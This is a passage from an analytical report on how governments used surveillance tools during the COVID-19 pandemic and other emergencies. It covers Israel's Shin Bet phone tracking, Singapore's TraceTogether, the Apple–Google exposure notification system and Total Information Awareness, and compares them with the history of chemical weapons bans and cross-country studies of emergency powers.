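- A health ministry official told a parliamentary committee that the tracking had mistakenly quarantined more than 12,000 people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*.
- The ministry granted more than 63 per cent of the appeals that people lodged under the July 2020 law.
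- Judges in the March 2021 case noted that about 40 per cent of the messages had proved unjustified on examination.
- All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* attributed to the High Court a total of about 400,000 people wrongly quarantined.

People who were nowhere near a patient are more likely to appeal, so the 63 per cent overstates the general error rate. The 12,000 probably understates the total, because many people would have sat out the quarantine without complaining. The figure of 400,000 is the least certain, but it is not absurd for a system that named half a million people in its first five months. The 96.5 per cent of contacts who never tested positive is a different measure, since a person can be exposed and not fall ill.

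The comptroller also found four incidents in which the service broke its own rules in ways that could affect privacy. But the service kept the data on separate servers and let only a few dozen employees see what the ministry sent.

### The case for speed

In the two weeks before mid-March 2020, Israel's confirmed cases rose from half a dozen to 178. The government argued that it could not run hundreds of interviews quickly, and that patients forget where they have been and cannot name the strangers at a synagogue service. A voluntary app would not reach the half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis without smartphones. A week into the phone tracing, the health ministry told parliament that interviews had uncovered only a third of the known sources of infection and phone data had uncovered the rest.

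The phone data found many infections. The 17,719 people equal 28.5 per cent of the patients whose details the ministry had sent. The intelligence minister, Eli Cohen, credited the service with saving some 300 lives, according to The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*. Any such estimate depends on how many of these people would have isolated anyway, because an interviewer had called or a relative at home was ill. That number cannot be worked out from the comptroller's figures.

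The argument for tracking people on grounds of speed was strongest in the first months. By November 2020 Israel employed about 3,000 interviewers. They completed at least 95 per cent of investigations as long as new cases stayed below 3,000 a day, and 89 per cent at the peak in January 2021, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021). But between October 2020 and January 2021 they met the target of identifying ten contacts per patient in only 5 to 20 per cent of cases.

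Interviews and phone tracking together had already flagged 48 per cent of those who tested positive by late January 2021, but the comptroller still had to recommend that the ministry and the Shin Bet work out what each method contributed. Israel's government needed that comparison to show, every three weeks, that it had no suitable alternative, yet it kept renewing the tracking without it. Verfassungsblog argues that having the Tool available weakened the motive to develop alternatives. The government's contact-tracing app never reached enough users to replace it.

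Governments with a ready database did not have to use it for contact tracing. Israel was the only Western democracy that publicly used its security service for this purpose, although Britain's agencies also held communications data in bulk. Daphne Barak-Erez, one of the Israeli judges, warned against reading too much into such comparisons, since some countries may have held back only because they lacked the technology.

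### Omicron: a rehearsed return

Israel reactivated the Tool in late November 2021, within days of the first reports of the Omicron variant. Weeks earlier the government had included the Tool in an exercise about an invented "omega" variant, according to *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, an article from the Israel Democracy Institute, a research institute in Jerusalem. So officials had planned for this second activation, though they seem to have improvised the first.

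The emergency regulations removed the threshold of 200 daily cases, because the aim was now to stop a new variant while it was still rare. They were otherwise narrower than the expired law, covering only confirmed or suspected Omicron carriers, reaching back seven days rather than 14 and expiring after five days. The High Court upheld them on their last day, relying partly on classified evidence that the petitioners could not see. That evening the government announced that it would not extend them. It cited professional reasons, but the institute's article attributes the decision to a cross-party group of members of parliament who opposed the tracing.

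Oren Gross expects each crisis to bring stronger emergency powers than the last. In this case the second use of emergency powers was smaller and far shorter, although the tool was better prepared. The end date mattered because the government had presented the regulations as a temporary measure until it could pass a statute, and it did not have the votes.

### The Shin Bet's wider role after the pandemic

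The contact tracing ended, but the Tool stayed, since counter-terrorism had always been its main purpose. The publicity helped the Tool's critics. In 2021 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), which had fought the tracing in court, challenged the clause that lets the government add to the Shin Bet's purposes. A freedom of information request had revealed that since 2004 governments had secretly used the clause to add four functions to the six in the law. In July 2024 the High Court limited the clause to extreme cases that require urgency or secrecy, with periodic review, according to ACRI's *Expanding the Authority of the Shin Bet*. The pandemic therefore left the government with less freedom to widen the service's role through this clause.

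ACRI also petitioned against the database itself in May 2022. According to Abukhdeir's *Limit the ISA's Surveillance Authorities Over Citizens and Residents*, ACRI argued that the service uses the database not only to prevent attacks but also for tasks such as assessing candidates for public posts. The High Court had never struck down an authorisation to use the Tool, even for tracing, so about:intel, a European forum on surveillance policy, expected the petition to be hard to win.

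After riots in May 2021, politicians also pushed the Shin Bet to take part in ordinary criminal investigations. According to ACRI's *Involvement of the Shin Bet in Criminal Investigations* (2025), the High Court dismissed a petition on the subject in May 2025, after the service had amended its secret procedure, under which no single criterion is now enough to justify its involvement.

In July 2026 the government gave the service about 365 million shekels and 130 new posts, including a unit against weapons smuggling, as part of a campaign against organised crime in Arab communities. A senior official denied that the service would replace the police (Kadri-Ovadia, 2026, *Government expands Shin Bet role in fight against Arab organized crime*). The national security minister criticised the previous head of the service for opposing such a role. A unit that traces smugglers could obviously use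 phone locations, but the decision was about the service's tasks, so it is not evidence of a new use of the Tool.

Days earlier, Israel's Channel 12 had reported that the service was using communications data to monitor journalists and their sources, particularly critics of the government. *The Shin Bet is Surveilling Journalists and Their Sources* (2026) describes ACRI's demand that the service stop immediately. If the report is right, this is the most serious expansion of the database's use, and neither a pandemic nor an attack prompted it. It would also suggest that the service's earlier reluctance to share the database or use it more widely depended heavily on who was running the service.

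### Moscow: protests came first

Moscow's city government announced in January 2020 that facial recognition was working on a large scale across its camera network. In February the mayor said that the city was using it to check whether people who had returned from China were staying at home. In mid-March the police said that the cameras had caught about 200 people breaking quarantine.

Moscow police appear to have used facial recognition against a protester before they used it to enforce quarantine, although people often describe the cameras as spreading from quarantine to protests. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that they had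 used facial recognition to identify him and then live facial recognition to find him, and that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

During the pandemic, the cameras served a purpose that many people could accept, and their use against dissent grew afterwards. Police used them to trace participants in the protests of early 2021, and in 2022 they stopped activists in the metro on days when protests seemed likely. A 2023 Reuters investigation of more than 2,000 court cases found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Russian law set few limits on police use of the cameras, so officials had no ban to lift, and the pandemic cannot have started the use of the cameras against protesters.

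### South Korea: the rules before the software

South Korea wrote its tracing rules after an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 38 people there in 2015. The government had at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading. Parliament then changed the infectious disease law so that health officials could obtain phone locations, card payments and camera footage of patients and suspected contacts without a court order. It also required them to publish patients' movements.

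When COVID-19 came, South Korean officials had the legal power to collect data on patients' movements but did so by hand. On 26 March 2020, about two months after the country's first case, the government launched software that connected investigators with phone and card companies. The government said that tracing a patient's route now took about ten minutes instead of a day. In May, after an outbreak in the nightclubs of Itaewon, a district of Seoul, phone companies supplied a list of more than 10,000 people who had been near the clubs, and the city asked them to get tested. Interviews alone would have missed many visitors, who had given false details or could not be reached.

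This case is the best example of the tools helping, and it supports Ackerman's advice to write emergency rules before the emergency. But the rules did not prevent harm. Local authorities published patients' routes in such detail that neighbours could recognise the patients, and some of the clubs in Itaewon served gay men, who risked being outed. The National Human Rights Commission had objected to the practice in March 2020, and the health authorities then told local governments to publish less.

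Evidence from elsewhere is limited. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review of the pandemic's first 18 months, included only 13 studies. One Chinese study combined interviews with phone locations and payment records, so its results are difficult to attribute to any one source.

### Tools built for the pandemic

Singapore launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020, 57 days after its first case. Phones exchanged signals by Bluetooth and kept a record of encounters, which users uploaded if they tested positive. Ministers promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under the general criminal procedure code, and had been able to since the app's launch. The police had done so once, in a murder investigation from May 2020.

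The promise had therefore never been a legal limit. By then almost 80 per cent of residents used the app or a wearable version of it. The disclosure caused an outcry, and within a month parliament passed a law that restricted police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. In February 2023 the government shut the system down and deleted the data, except the data in that murder case.

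In Germany, restaurants kept paper guest lists for contact tracing, and police in several states consulted them. In November 2020, federal law banned using such data for anything but contact tracing, though it could still be collected. Luca, a private app that 13 of the 16 states paid for, replaced the lists with a digital check-in. Its makers encrypted the data so that a health office and the venue could unlock it only together.

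In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a pub in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for help, and the office got the pub to release its guest data from the Luca app as if a guest had been infected. The police contacted 21 people. When journalists reported this in January 2022, the prosecutors admitted that they had no legal basis and apologised. Several states soon ended their contracts with Luca. The app's encryption worked as designed, but the health office and the pub, which together held the keys, both agreed to unlock the data. Any safeguard that depends on two parties could fail in the same way if neither has a reason to refuse the police.

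In February 2020, Chinese cities began introducing health codes, which labeled people green, yellow or red on their phones. A red code could keep someone off trains or send them into quarantine. In April 2022, four small banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. That June, some depositors traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and their codes turned red on the way although they had not been near an outbreak.

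The city's disciplinary body found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and it punished five officials. Hundreds of depositors protested in Zhengzhou the next month anyway. The officials had responded to a crisis of public order with a tool that the pandemic had already brought into wide use. China wound the codes down after it abandoned its strict COVID-19 policy in December 2022.

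### Existing tools and new ones compared

| Tool | Before the pandemic | Use beyond the pandemic | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tool, Israel | Working database | Counter-terrorism, its original purpose | Tracing ended in 2021; the database remains |
| Moscow's cameras | Working system | Arrests of protesters, from 2019 | No |
| South Korea's tracing system | Law, but no software | None comparable is known | The law remains |
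| TraceTogether, Singapore | Nothing | A murder investigation | Yes, in 2023 |
| Luca, Germany | Nothing | Search for witnesses to a death | Yes, as a tracing tool, in 2022 |
| Health codes, China | Nothing | Stopping bank depositors from travelling | Yes, after December 2022 |

Governments without a tool soon had one. In the simple model, if political pressure lasts 600 days on average, Singapore's 57-day delay lowers the chance of use in a crisis only from 50 to 45 per cent. A ban on building tracing systems before 2020 would have delayed tracing by some weeks at the start, when speed mattered most for health, and would have prevented little of the tracking that followed. Israel's database is an exception, because no government could have collected years of phone records on its whole population in a few weeks. But the tracing needed only the previous two weeks of data, which phone companies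 could have supplied, as they did in South Korea.

The existing tools were harder to remove, though. Singapore could delete TraceTogether without giving up anything else, but the Shin Bet keeps its database, so Israel could end the tracing only by relying on rules about how the agency uses it. New tools were no safer from function creep while they lasted. Police in Singapore asked for TraceTogether data in an ordinary murder case within about two months of the app's launch.

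## Comparison cases: tools that were never built, were dismantled or stayed unused

Singapore's police could ask for TraceTogether data because a central server could turn the codes on a patient's phone back into phone numbers and identities. Police in England and Wales could not have got such data from the NHS COVID-19 app, which came out in September 2020, because no server held a list of who had met whom. The British government had wanted such a list and spent three months on an app to collect one, but gave up mainly because the app hardly worked on iPhones.

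### The contact list that governments could not get

On 10 April 2020 Apple and Google, whose software runs almost all smartphones, announced a joint system for warning people who had been near someone infected. Hoepman (2020), in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework*, explains how it works:

1. Each day the phone generates a random key. From the key it computes a code, the identifier, which it broadcasts by Bluetooth and replaces every 10 to 20 minutes.
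2. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive and delete them after 14 days.
3. If a user tests positive and agrees to warn others, the phone uploads its own keys from the past 14 days to the health authority's server.
4. Other phones download these keys, recompute the identifiers and compare them with the ones they have stored.
5. If one matches, the operating system gives the app the day of the encounter and a risk score, and the app warns the user.

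The identifier for interval i of a day is f(K, i), where K is that day's key and f is a public function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. According to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification v1.2*, the identifier changes about every 15 minutes so that nobody can track the phone by its signal. A patient uploads 14 keys, from which other phones can recompute some 1,300 identifiers. The upload reveals to the server that the owner of those keys tested positive, but not whom they met or where. In a central system like Singapore's, the patient instead uploads the identifiers their phone received from others.

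To use the system, governments had to accept the companies' terms, which ruled out central matching and location data. France wanted to keep its own design, so it asked Apple to let its app, StopCovid, use Bluetooth in the background, which iPhones normally block. Apple refused, according to French officials quoted in NDTV's *France accuses Apple of refusing help with StopCovid app*. France launched the app anyway in June 2020. In its first three weeks, when few people were infected, it alerted 14 people.

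Britain tested its own contact-tracing app and a prototype built on the Apple and Google system. Gould and Bailie (2020), two officials in charge of the work, reported to the health secretary in *NHS COVID 19 App* that the government's app registered 69 per cent of encounters on Android phones but 4 per cent on iPhones. The prototype registered 99 per cent on both, although it was worse at judging distance. Three days after their report, the health secretary switched to the Apple and Google system.

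Apple and Google also enforced their terms after launch, setting limits that no parliament had voted on. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* (Meyer, 2021) reports that in April 2021 the companies blocked an update to the NHS app that would have asked users who tested positive to share the list of venues they had visited. Scotland avoided the problem by putting its venue check-in into a separate app. *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Apple also turned down Petrie's proposal to let users who had received a warning and then tested positive choose to share more data with health officials.

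### What the missing list cost

The system's benefits were hard to measure because researchers could not see who had received a warning from whom. The best estimates come from places where many people used it. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the app's contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. The range is wide because the researchers had to assume how much people reduced their contacts after a warning. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* used a similar model and estimated that 64,000 cases were prevented in a year.

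A Belgian study found much less. Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023), in *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, questioned infected students in Leuven and their contacts. Of the infected students, 46 per cent used the app, and 49 per cent of those users shared their result. Among the contacts, 45 per cent used the app, and 43 per cent of the users who should have received a warning did. With these losses combined, about 4 per cent of exposed contacts received a warning, and interviews found ten times as many cases as the app did.

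Some critics blame the design. White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health*, argue that a decentralised app cannot warn people quickly without also sending many false alarms, and that a central one could. In Leuven, low use of the app limited how much a central list could have helped. Even if every infected user had shared the result and every warning had arrived, only 21 per cent of contacts (0.46 × 0.45) would have received one. A central system in New South Wales was also inaccurate. Geenen and colleagues cite a study in which only 39 per cent of the contacts it registered met the official definition of a close contact.

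The loss to research is easier to attribute to the design. Masel and colleagues note that an app whose users consented to share data could have tracked changes in the virus's incubation period almost in real time, when interviewers were too busy to do so. Singapore used the number of contacts per patient to adjust its distancing rules, but health officials elsewhere could not do this with Apple and Google's system. According to Masel and colleagues, the companies had little incentive to do more. Offering something improved their reputations, but a more effective system would have added little to that and exposed them to criticism over privacy.

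Hoepman doubts that the design removed the danger at all. The matching code sits in the operating system, so a user can switch it off but cannot uninstall it. He calls it "a dormant functionality for mass surveillance". An app could report each match to a central server without telling the user. Police could enter a murder victim's keys as if the victim were infected and learn whose phones had been nearby. The companies prevent such uses by vetting apps, and Google promised in *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* that only health authorities would use the system, and only for the pandemic.

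According to Hoepman, Apple and Google had built a stored capability, and a limit the companies set on its use kept it within its purpose. But it stored much less than Israel's Tool. Phones kept records of encounters for two weeks, and only if their owners had switched the system on. An official who wanted to misuse it would have needed the companies' approval and would still have found no records from earlier years. Nobody has reported such a misuse.

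### Norway deletes its data

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, was closer to a surveillance system than TraceTogether was, because it recorded location as well as contacts. The government issued a regulation for it on 27 March 2020 without consulting the public, and launched the app on 16 April. Every 20 minutes, phones sent their GPS positions and encounters to a central store, which kept them for 30 days. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021) reports that the app collected data nationwide, although the health institute was testing the warnings in only three municipalities. In three weeks it collected 9 billion GPS positions that nobody used.

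In June the data protection authority gave notice of a temporary ban. It thought the app's intrusion was no longer justified when so few Norwegians were infected, according to the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020). The health institute disagreed, but it stopped collecting data on 16 June and promised to delete what it had. In the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020), the institute's director warned that the country would be less able to stop new outbreaks and asked users to keep the app on their phones so that the institute could quickly reactivate it.

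That request would have kept the app in reserve, with nearly 600,000 active users. When infections rose again in the autumn, officials did not reactivate it. The government repealed the regulation on 9 October and commissioned a new app on the Apple and Google system, using code from Denmark's app. It came out on 21 December, so Norway had no tracing app for six months, including the start of the second wave.

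Deleting the data probably mattered less than it seems. The old app kept positions for only 30 days, so if officials had switched it back on, it would have collected a full set again within a month. Public distrust and the regulator were stronger barriers. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* reports that Norwegian law would have allowed the second app to pass contacts' names to the tracing teams, as Iceland's could, but that the first app had made such a feature hard to launch. By October 2021, 5,664 of some 210,000 infected Norwegians, or 2.7 per cent, had used the second app to warn others. The article calls that app harmless but probably useless.

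Other countries closed their apps because few people used them or because tracing had ended. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* found that most had stopped using such tools after the pandemic's first 18 months because few people had adopted them. Britain closed its app in April 2023. Germany put its Corona-Warn-App into a sleep mode that June and told users they could leave it installed in case of another pandemic. A sleeping app holds no old contacts, so keeping it ready does little harm to privacy, whereas a database like the Shin Bet's can be kept ready only by continuing to collect data.

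### Total Information Awareness: the code moves on

In September 2003, Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a surveillance research programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, before it went into service. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco 2003), a report for Congress, describes a plan to combine new tools that would search government databases and the personal records of people in the United States to detect, anticipate and warn of terrorist attacks. John Poindexter, formerly President Reagan's national security adviser, ran the programme from 2002 until he resigned in August 2003 after months of public criticism.

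The law that defunded the programme, printed in the Congressional Record as *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred spending on it, on "any successor program" in any department and on the parts that DARPA had developed. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which a classified annex described. Agencies could deploy those tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Congress therefore allowed part of the technology to be built but restricted its use.

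Drawing on documents and intelligence sources, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) revealed that two important parts of TIA had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, an office at NSA headquarters. One was the prototype that tied the other tools together, which its contractor renamed Basketball. The other was Genoa II, software to help analysts foresee attacks, which became Topsail. Much of the funding continued under the same contracts. An employee of the contractor reminded colleagues by email that the old programme "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

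Knowledge and code therefore survived, at least for a while. Basketball was funded until at least September 2004, and by early 2006 the government was cancelling Topsail for lack of money. It is much less clear whether anyone ever used the tools to search Americans' records. Poindexter's former deputy told National Journal that the NSA had not used them for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but that he could not speak for what the agency did outside it. When Senator Ron Wyden asked in 2006 whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere, Michael Hayden, the NSA's former director, offered to answer in closed session.

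Before the vote, Poindexter had given speeches about the programme and DARPA had invited contractors to conferences on it, as the journalist Shane Harris said in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*. After the vote, the surviving parts were classified, and the public could no longer follow the work. National Journal reported that the move may also have ended or reduced the research on protecting privacy. The vote did not affect the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, which was still secret.

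### The Geneva Protocol: weapons that states could keep

The longest test of a use-only ban concerns poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), it came out of a conference on the arms trade, at a time when nothing restricted sales of chemical agents. The United States had proposed banning their export, but countries without a chemical industry objected that the producers would then keep the weapons for themselves. The same chemicals also had ordinary industrial uses. Delegates settled on a ban on use instead.

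The Protocol left states free to develop, produce and stockpile the weapons, and it provided no means of checking compliance. Many parties also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the Protocol was in practice an agreement not to use the weapons first, as NTI's *Geneva Protocol* explains. Only a state that has the weapons can retaliate in kind, so the reservations gave governments a reason to stockpile them.

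Countries used chemical or biological weapons in three large wars despite the Geneva Protocol. Italy, a party since 1928, sprayed mustard gas from aircraft over Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 and called it a reprisal. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, used gas in China from 1937 and spread plague there with infected fleas. Iraq, a party since 1931, used mustard gas and later nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. United Nations experts confirmed the attacks in 1984, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for them, and they continued until 1988.

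On the European battlefields of the Second World War, armies with far larger stocks of poison gas did not use them, although the German state murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, with gas in extermination camps. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, and Britain and the United States held large amounts of mustard gas. Fear did push officials towards using gas. In June 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of its army proposed gas attacks on German troops on the beaches, and Churchill wanted the stocks ready. In July 1944, with flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider using gas against Germany, and they advised against it.

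Most historians credit the restraint largely to fear of retaliation, along with doubts about how useful gas was to fast-moving armies. German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. Ethiopia, China and Iran could not retaliate with chemical weapons when the attacks on them began. If the historians are right, the stockpiles helped to prevent use in Europe, and the law gave comparatively little protection where only one side had the weapons. Storing the weapons was also dangerous. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the leak killed more than 80 people.

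### Two bans on possession

The conventions of 1972 and 1993 closed the gap by banning the weapons themselves. They differ from each other mainly in inspection.

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Use in war | Development, production and possession | Development, production, possession and use |
| Inspectors | None | None | A permanent organisation in The Hague |
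| Best-known breaches by members | Italy in Ethiopia; Iraq against Iran | The Soviet weapons programme | Syria's attacks after it joined in 2013 |

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military cause only in 1992. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks, but some material survived, as parts of Total Information Awareness did after its formal end. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small store of shellfish toxin against the president's orders.

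The chemical convention has done better. All but four states have joined, and its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of agents and finished destroying them under inspection in July 2023. Its worst failure is Syria, which joined after a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. Western governments also accuse Russia of using a choking agent in Ukraine. These breaches are serious, but they are smaller than Iraq's use of gas through five years of war. A government that wants to use nerve agents now has to make them first or have kept a hidden stock.

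### Why software is harder to abolish

Nerve agent takes a factory to make and an incinerator to destroy, but a face-matching program can be copied in minutes, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. The American contractors on Total Information Awareness kept working on it after it formally ended because they still had the code and the people who understood it.

Inspectors can weigh and sample a weapons stockpile, but they cannot show that a police force has no copy of a program. A ban on owning such software would therefore resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, under which other governments wrongly believed for years that the Soviet Union had ended its weapons programme. Inspectors could more easily check the physical parts of a system by counting cameras, servers and the data links between them.

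Toxic chemicals and AI systems both have the problem of dual use. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in amounts that fit that purpose, so a waterworks may hold chlorine but an artillery unit may not fill shells with it. Amounts are a poor guide to software, since the same matching program can unlock a phone or search a crowd. The size of a watchlist or the number of connected cameras would be closer equivalents, but officials can change both quickly.

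Fear of retaliation is the strongest explanation for restraint over chemical weapons in Europe during the Second World War, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from police with stored surveillance tools. Germany had reason to fear British gas, whereas a city that switches on live face matching need not fear that its residents will do the same to it. Police are closer to Italy's position in Ethiopia, where only one side had gas.

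### Whether absence protected better

During the pandemic, not collecting people's identities protected them better than rules on how the data could be used did. In England, the health department agreed in October 2020 to let police forces check whether the manual tracing service, which held names and addresses, had told particular people to isolate. The police could not do this through the contact-tracing app because it did not record who its users were. Users of Singapore's TraceTogether app had only ministers' promises to protect them.

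The tools stayed absent, however, only while someone outside the government controlled a part that the government could not replace. Apple and Google controlled Bluetooth on the phones, and no emergency decree could have produced a substitute during the pandemic. This also left a public health decision with two companies that voters could not remove. Congress had no such control over the code of Total Information Awareness, and Norway's officials could have refilled their database in a month if the regulator and the public had let them. The chemical convention needed decades and a permanent inspectorate to make the absence of chemical weapons last.

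How much was lost by not having the missing tool depends on how much better it would have worked, which nobody has measured for tracing apps. If the central estimate by Kendall and colleagues is right, a design that prevented a tenth more deaths would have saved about 960 people in England and Wales in a year. The Leuven figures suggest that having more users would have been an easier way to achieve this than keeping a central list. Britain's central app, with its 4 per cent detection on iPhones, would have saved far fewer people than the one that replaced it. An effective central app would have required Apple's cooperation. It would also have given the government a record of the encounters of millions of people, and only a law could have stopped police forces in England and Wales from requesting it.

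## Surveys and cross-country studies of emergency powers

Unlike historians, researchers who compare countries start from a list of states or a sample of citizens, so they also count the crises in which nothing happened.

### When governments declare an emergency

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of the research on governments' emergency powers. According to their *State of Emergency* (2024), nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency rules, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. To compare the rules, they built an index, described in *This time is different?* (2021), that runs from 0 to 1 and has no item on surveillance. Half of it scores how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who may declare one, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The other half scores the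 powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media.

Governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes it easy. Countries without emergency rules in their constitutions, which usually rely on ordinary statutes, declare emergencies more often than countries with them. So writing emergency powers into a constitution does not seem to encourage their use, perhaps because the text also sets conditions. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that even governments that came to power in a military coup seem to be subject to these constraints.

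In a study of 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that more terrorist attacks made governments more likely to declare a state of emergency, and that governments declared fewer emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected voters to dislike the declarations. This is some evidence for the restraint that Oren Gross hoped for, in which officials hesitate because they cannot be sure how the public will judge them.

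The pandemic produced far more declarations than any earlier crisis. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency, about half of the world's governments. Lundgren and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, counted as many declarations in the first wave as in the preceding decade. Over the whole pandemic the number reached at least 125, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether governments declared emergencies during the pandemic to save lives, and concluded that political incentives explained these declarations much as they had explained earlier ones.

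They also found that governments can use decrees instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president declared no emergency but issued about 50 emergency decrees, and India imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. The International Law Association's *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2025) treats undeclared emergencies as a separate type. A government could likewise activate an AI system it has built but not used without declaring an emergency, and a count of declarations would miss it.

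### Breaking the rules and returning to normal

Most governments keep to their constitutions in an emergency, at least formally. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, went beyond its powers or kept the emergency going past the constitutional limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, governments that needed the approval of a second chamber of parliament also broke the rules more often than those that did not. This doesn't necessarily mean they abused their powers more, since a stricter procedure gives a government more rules to break.

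The pandemic reversed the pattern for democracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both raised the risk. One possible reason is that independent courts bring breaches to light. In July 2021, for example, Spain's constitutional court held that the government had used the wrong type of emergency to confine people to their homes. But the result weakens the assumption that a country with a strong legal tradition will respect a ban on a tool when a new kind of threat appears. Israel's first two phone searches for coronavirus contacts also had no legal basis.

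Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, followed 850 emergencies and measured how long each country took to regain its earlier institutional quality and protection of civil liberties. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, while others took very long or may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power. These results give partial support to both sides of the debate over the ratchet effect, and they suggest that the size of the power at stake affects how long it lasts. They don't show whether individual tools stayed in use, since a country's civil liberties score can recover while a camera network keeps running.

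Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the yearly risk were 4 per cent without an emergency (an invented figure), it would be 7 per cent with one, so most democracies under an emergency would still not erode that year. It is hard to say how much of the difference the emergency itself causes, because the insurgencies and economic collapses that lead governments to declare emergencies also damage democracy directly.

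Natural disasters allow a cleaner comparison because governments do not cause them. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, for a given number of people affected, more died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They suspect that governments use the powers for their own ends. But the link did not differ detectably between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not, which is odd if using the powers causes the extra deaths. Poorly governed countries may have both more permissive constitutions and worse rescue services. The finding still counts against the claim that broad powers held in reserve save lives.

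### Democratic standards during the pandemic

V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, tracked pandemic measures in 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) combined seven kinds of violation, such as discrimination, abusive enforcement and limits on the media or parliament, into an index from 0 to 1. The number of countries at each level changed as follows:

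| Period | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
| October to December 2020 | 28 | 52 | 44 | 20 |
| April to June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |

The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 over the year. The share of countries with moderate or major violations fell from two thirds to 42 per cent, but most of the improvement came in 2020, and the number of major violators barely changed after that. Media restrictions were the most common serious problem, with 98 governments imposing major limits in at least one quarter. Courts helped in some places. Lesotho's score dropped from 0.4 to 0.1 after its high court ruled that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against him and later had the judges removed.

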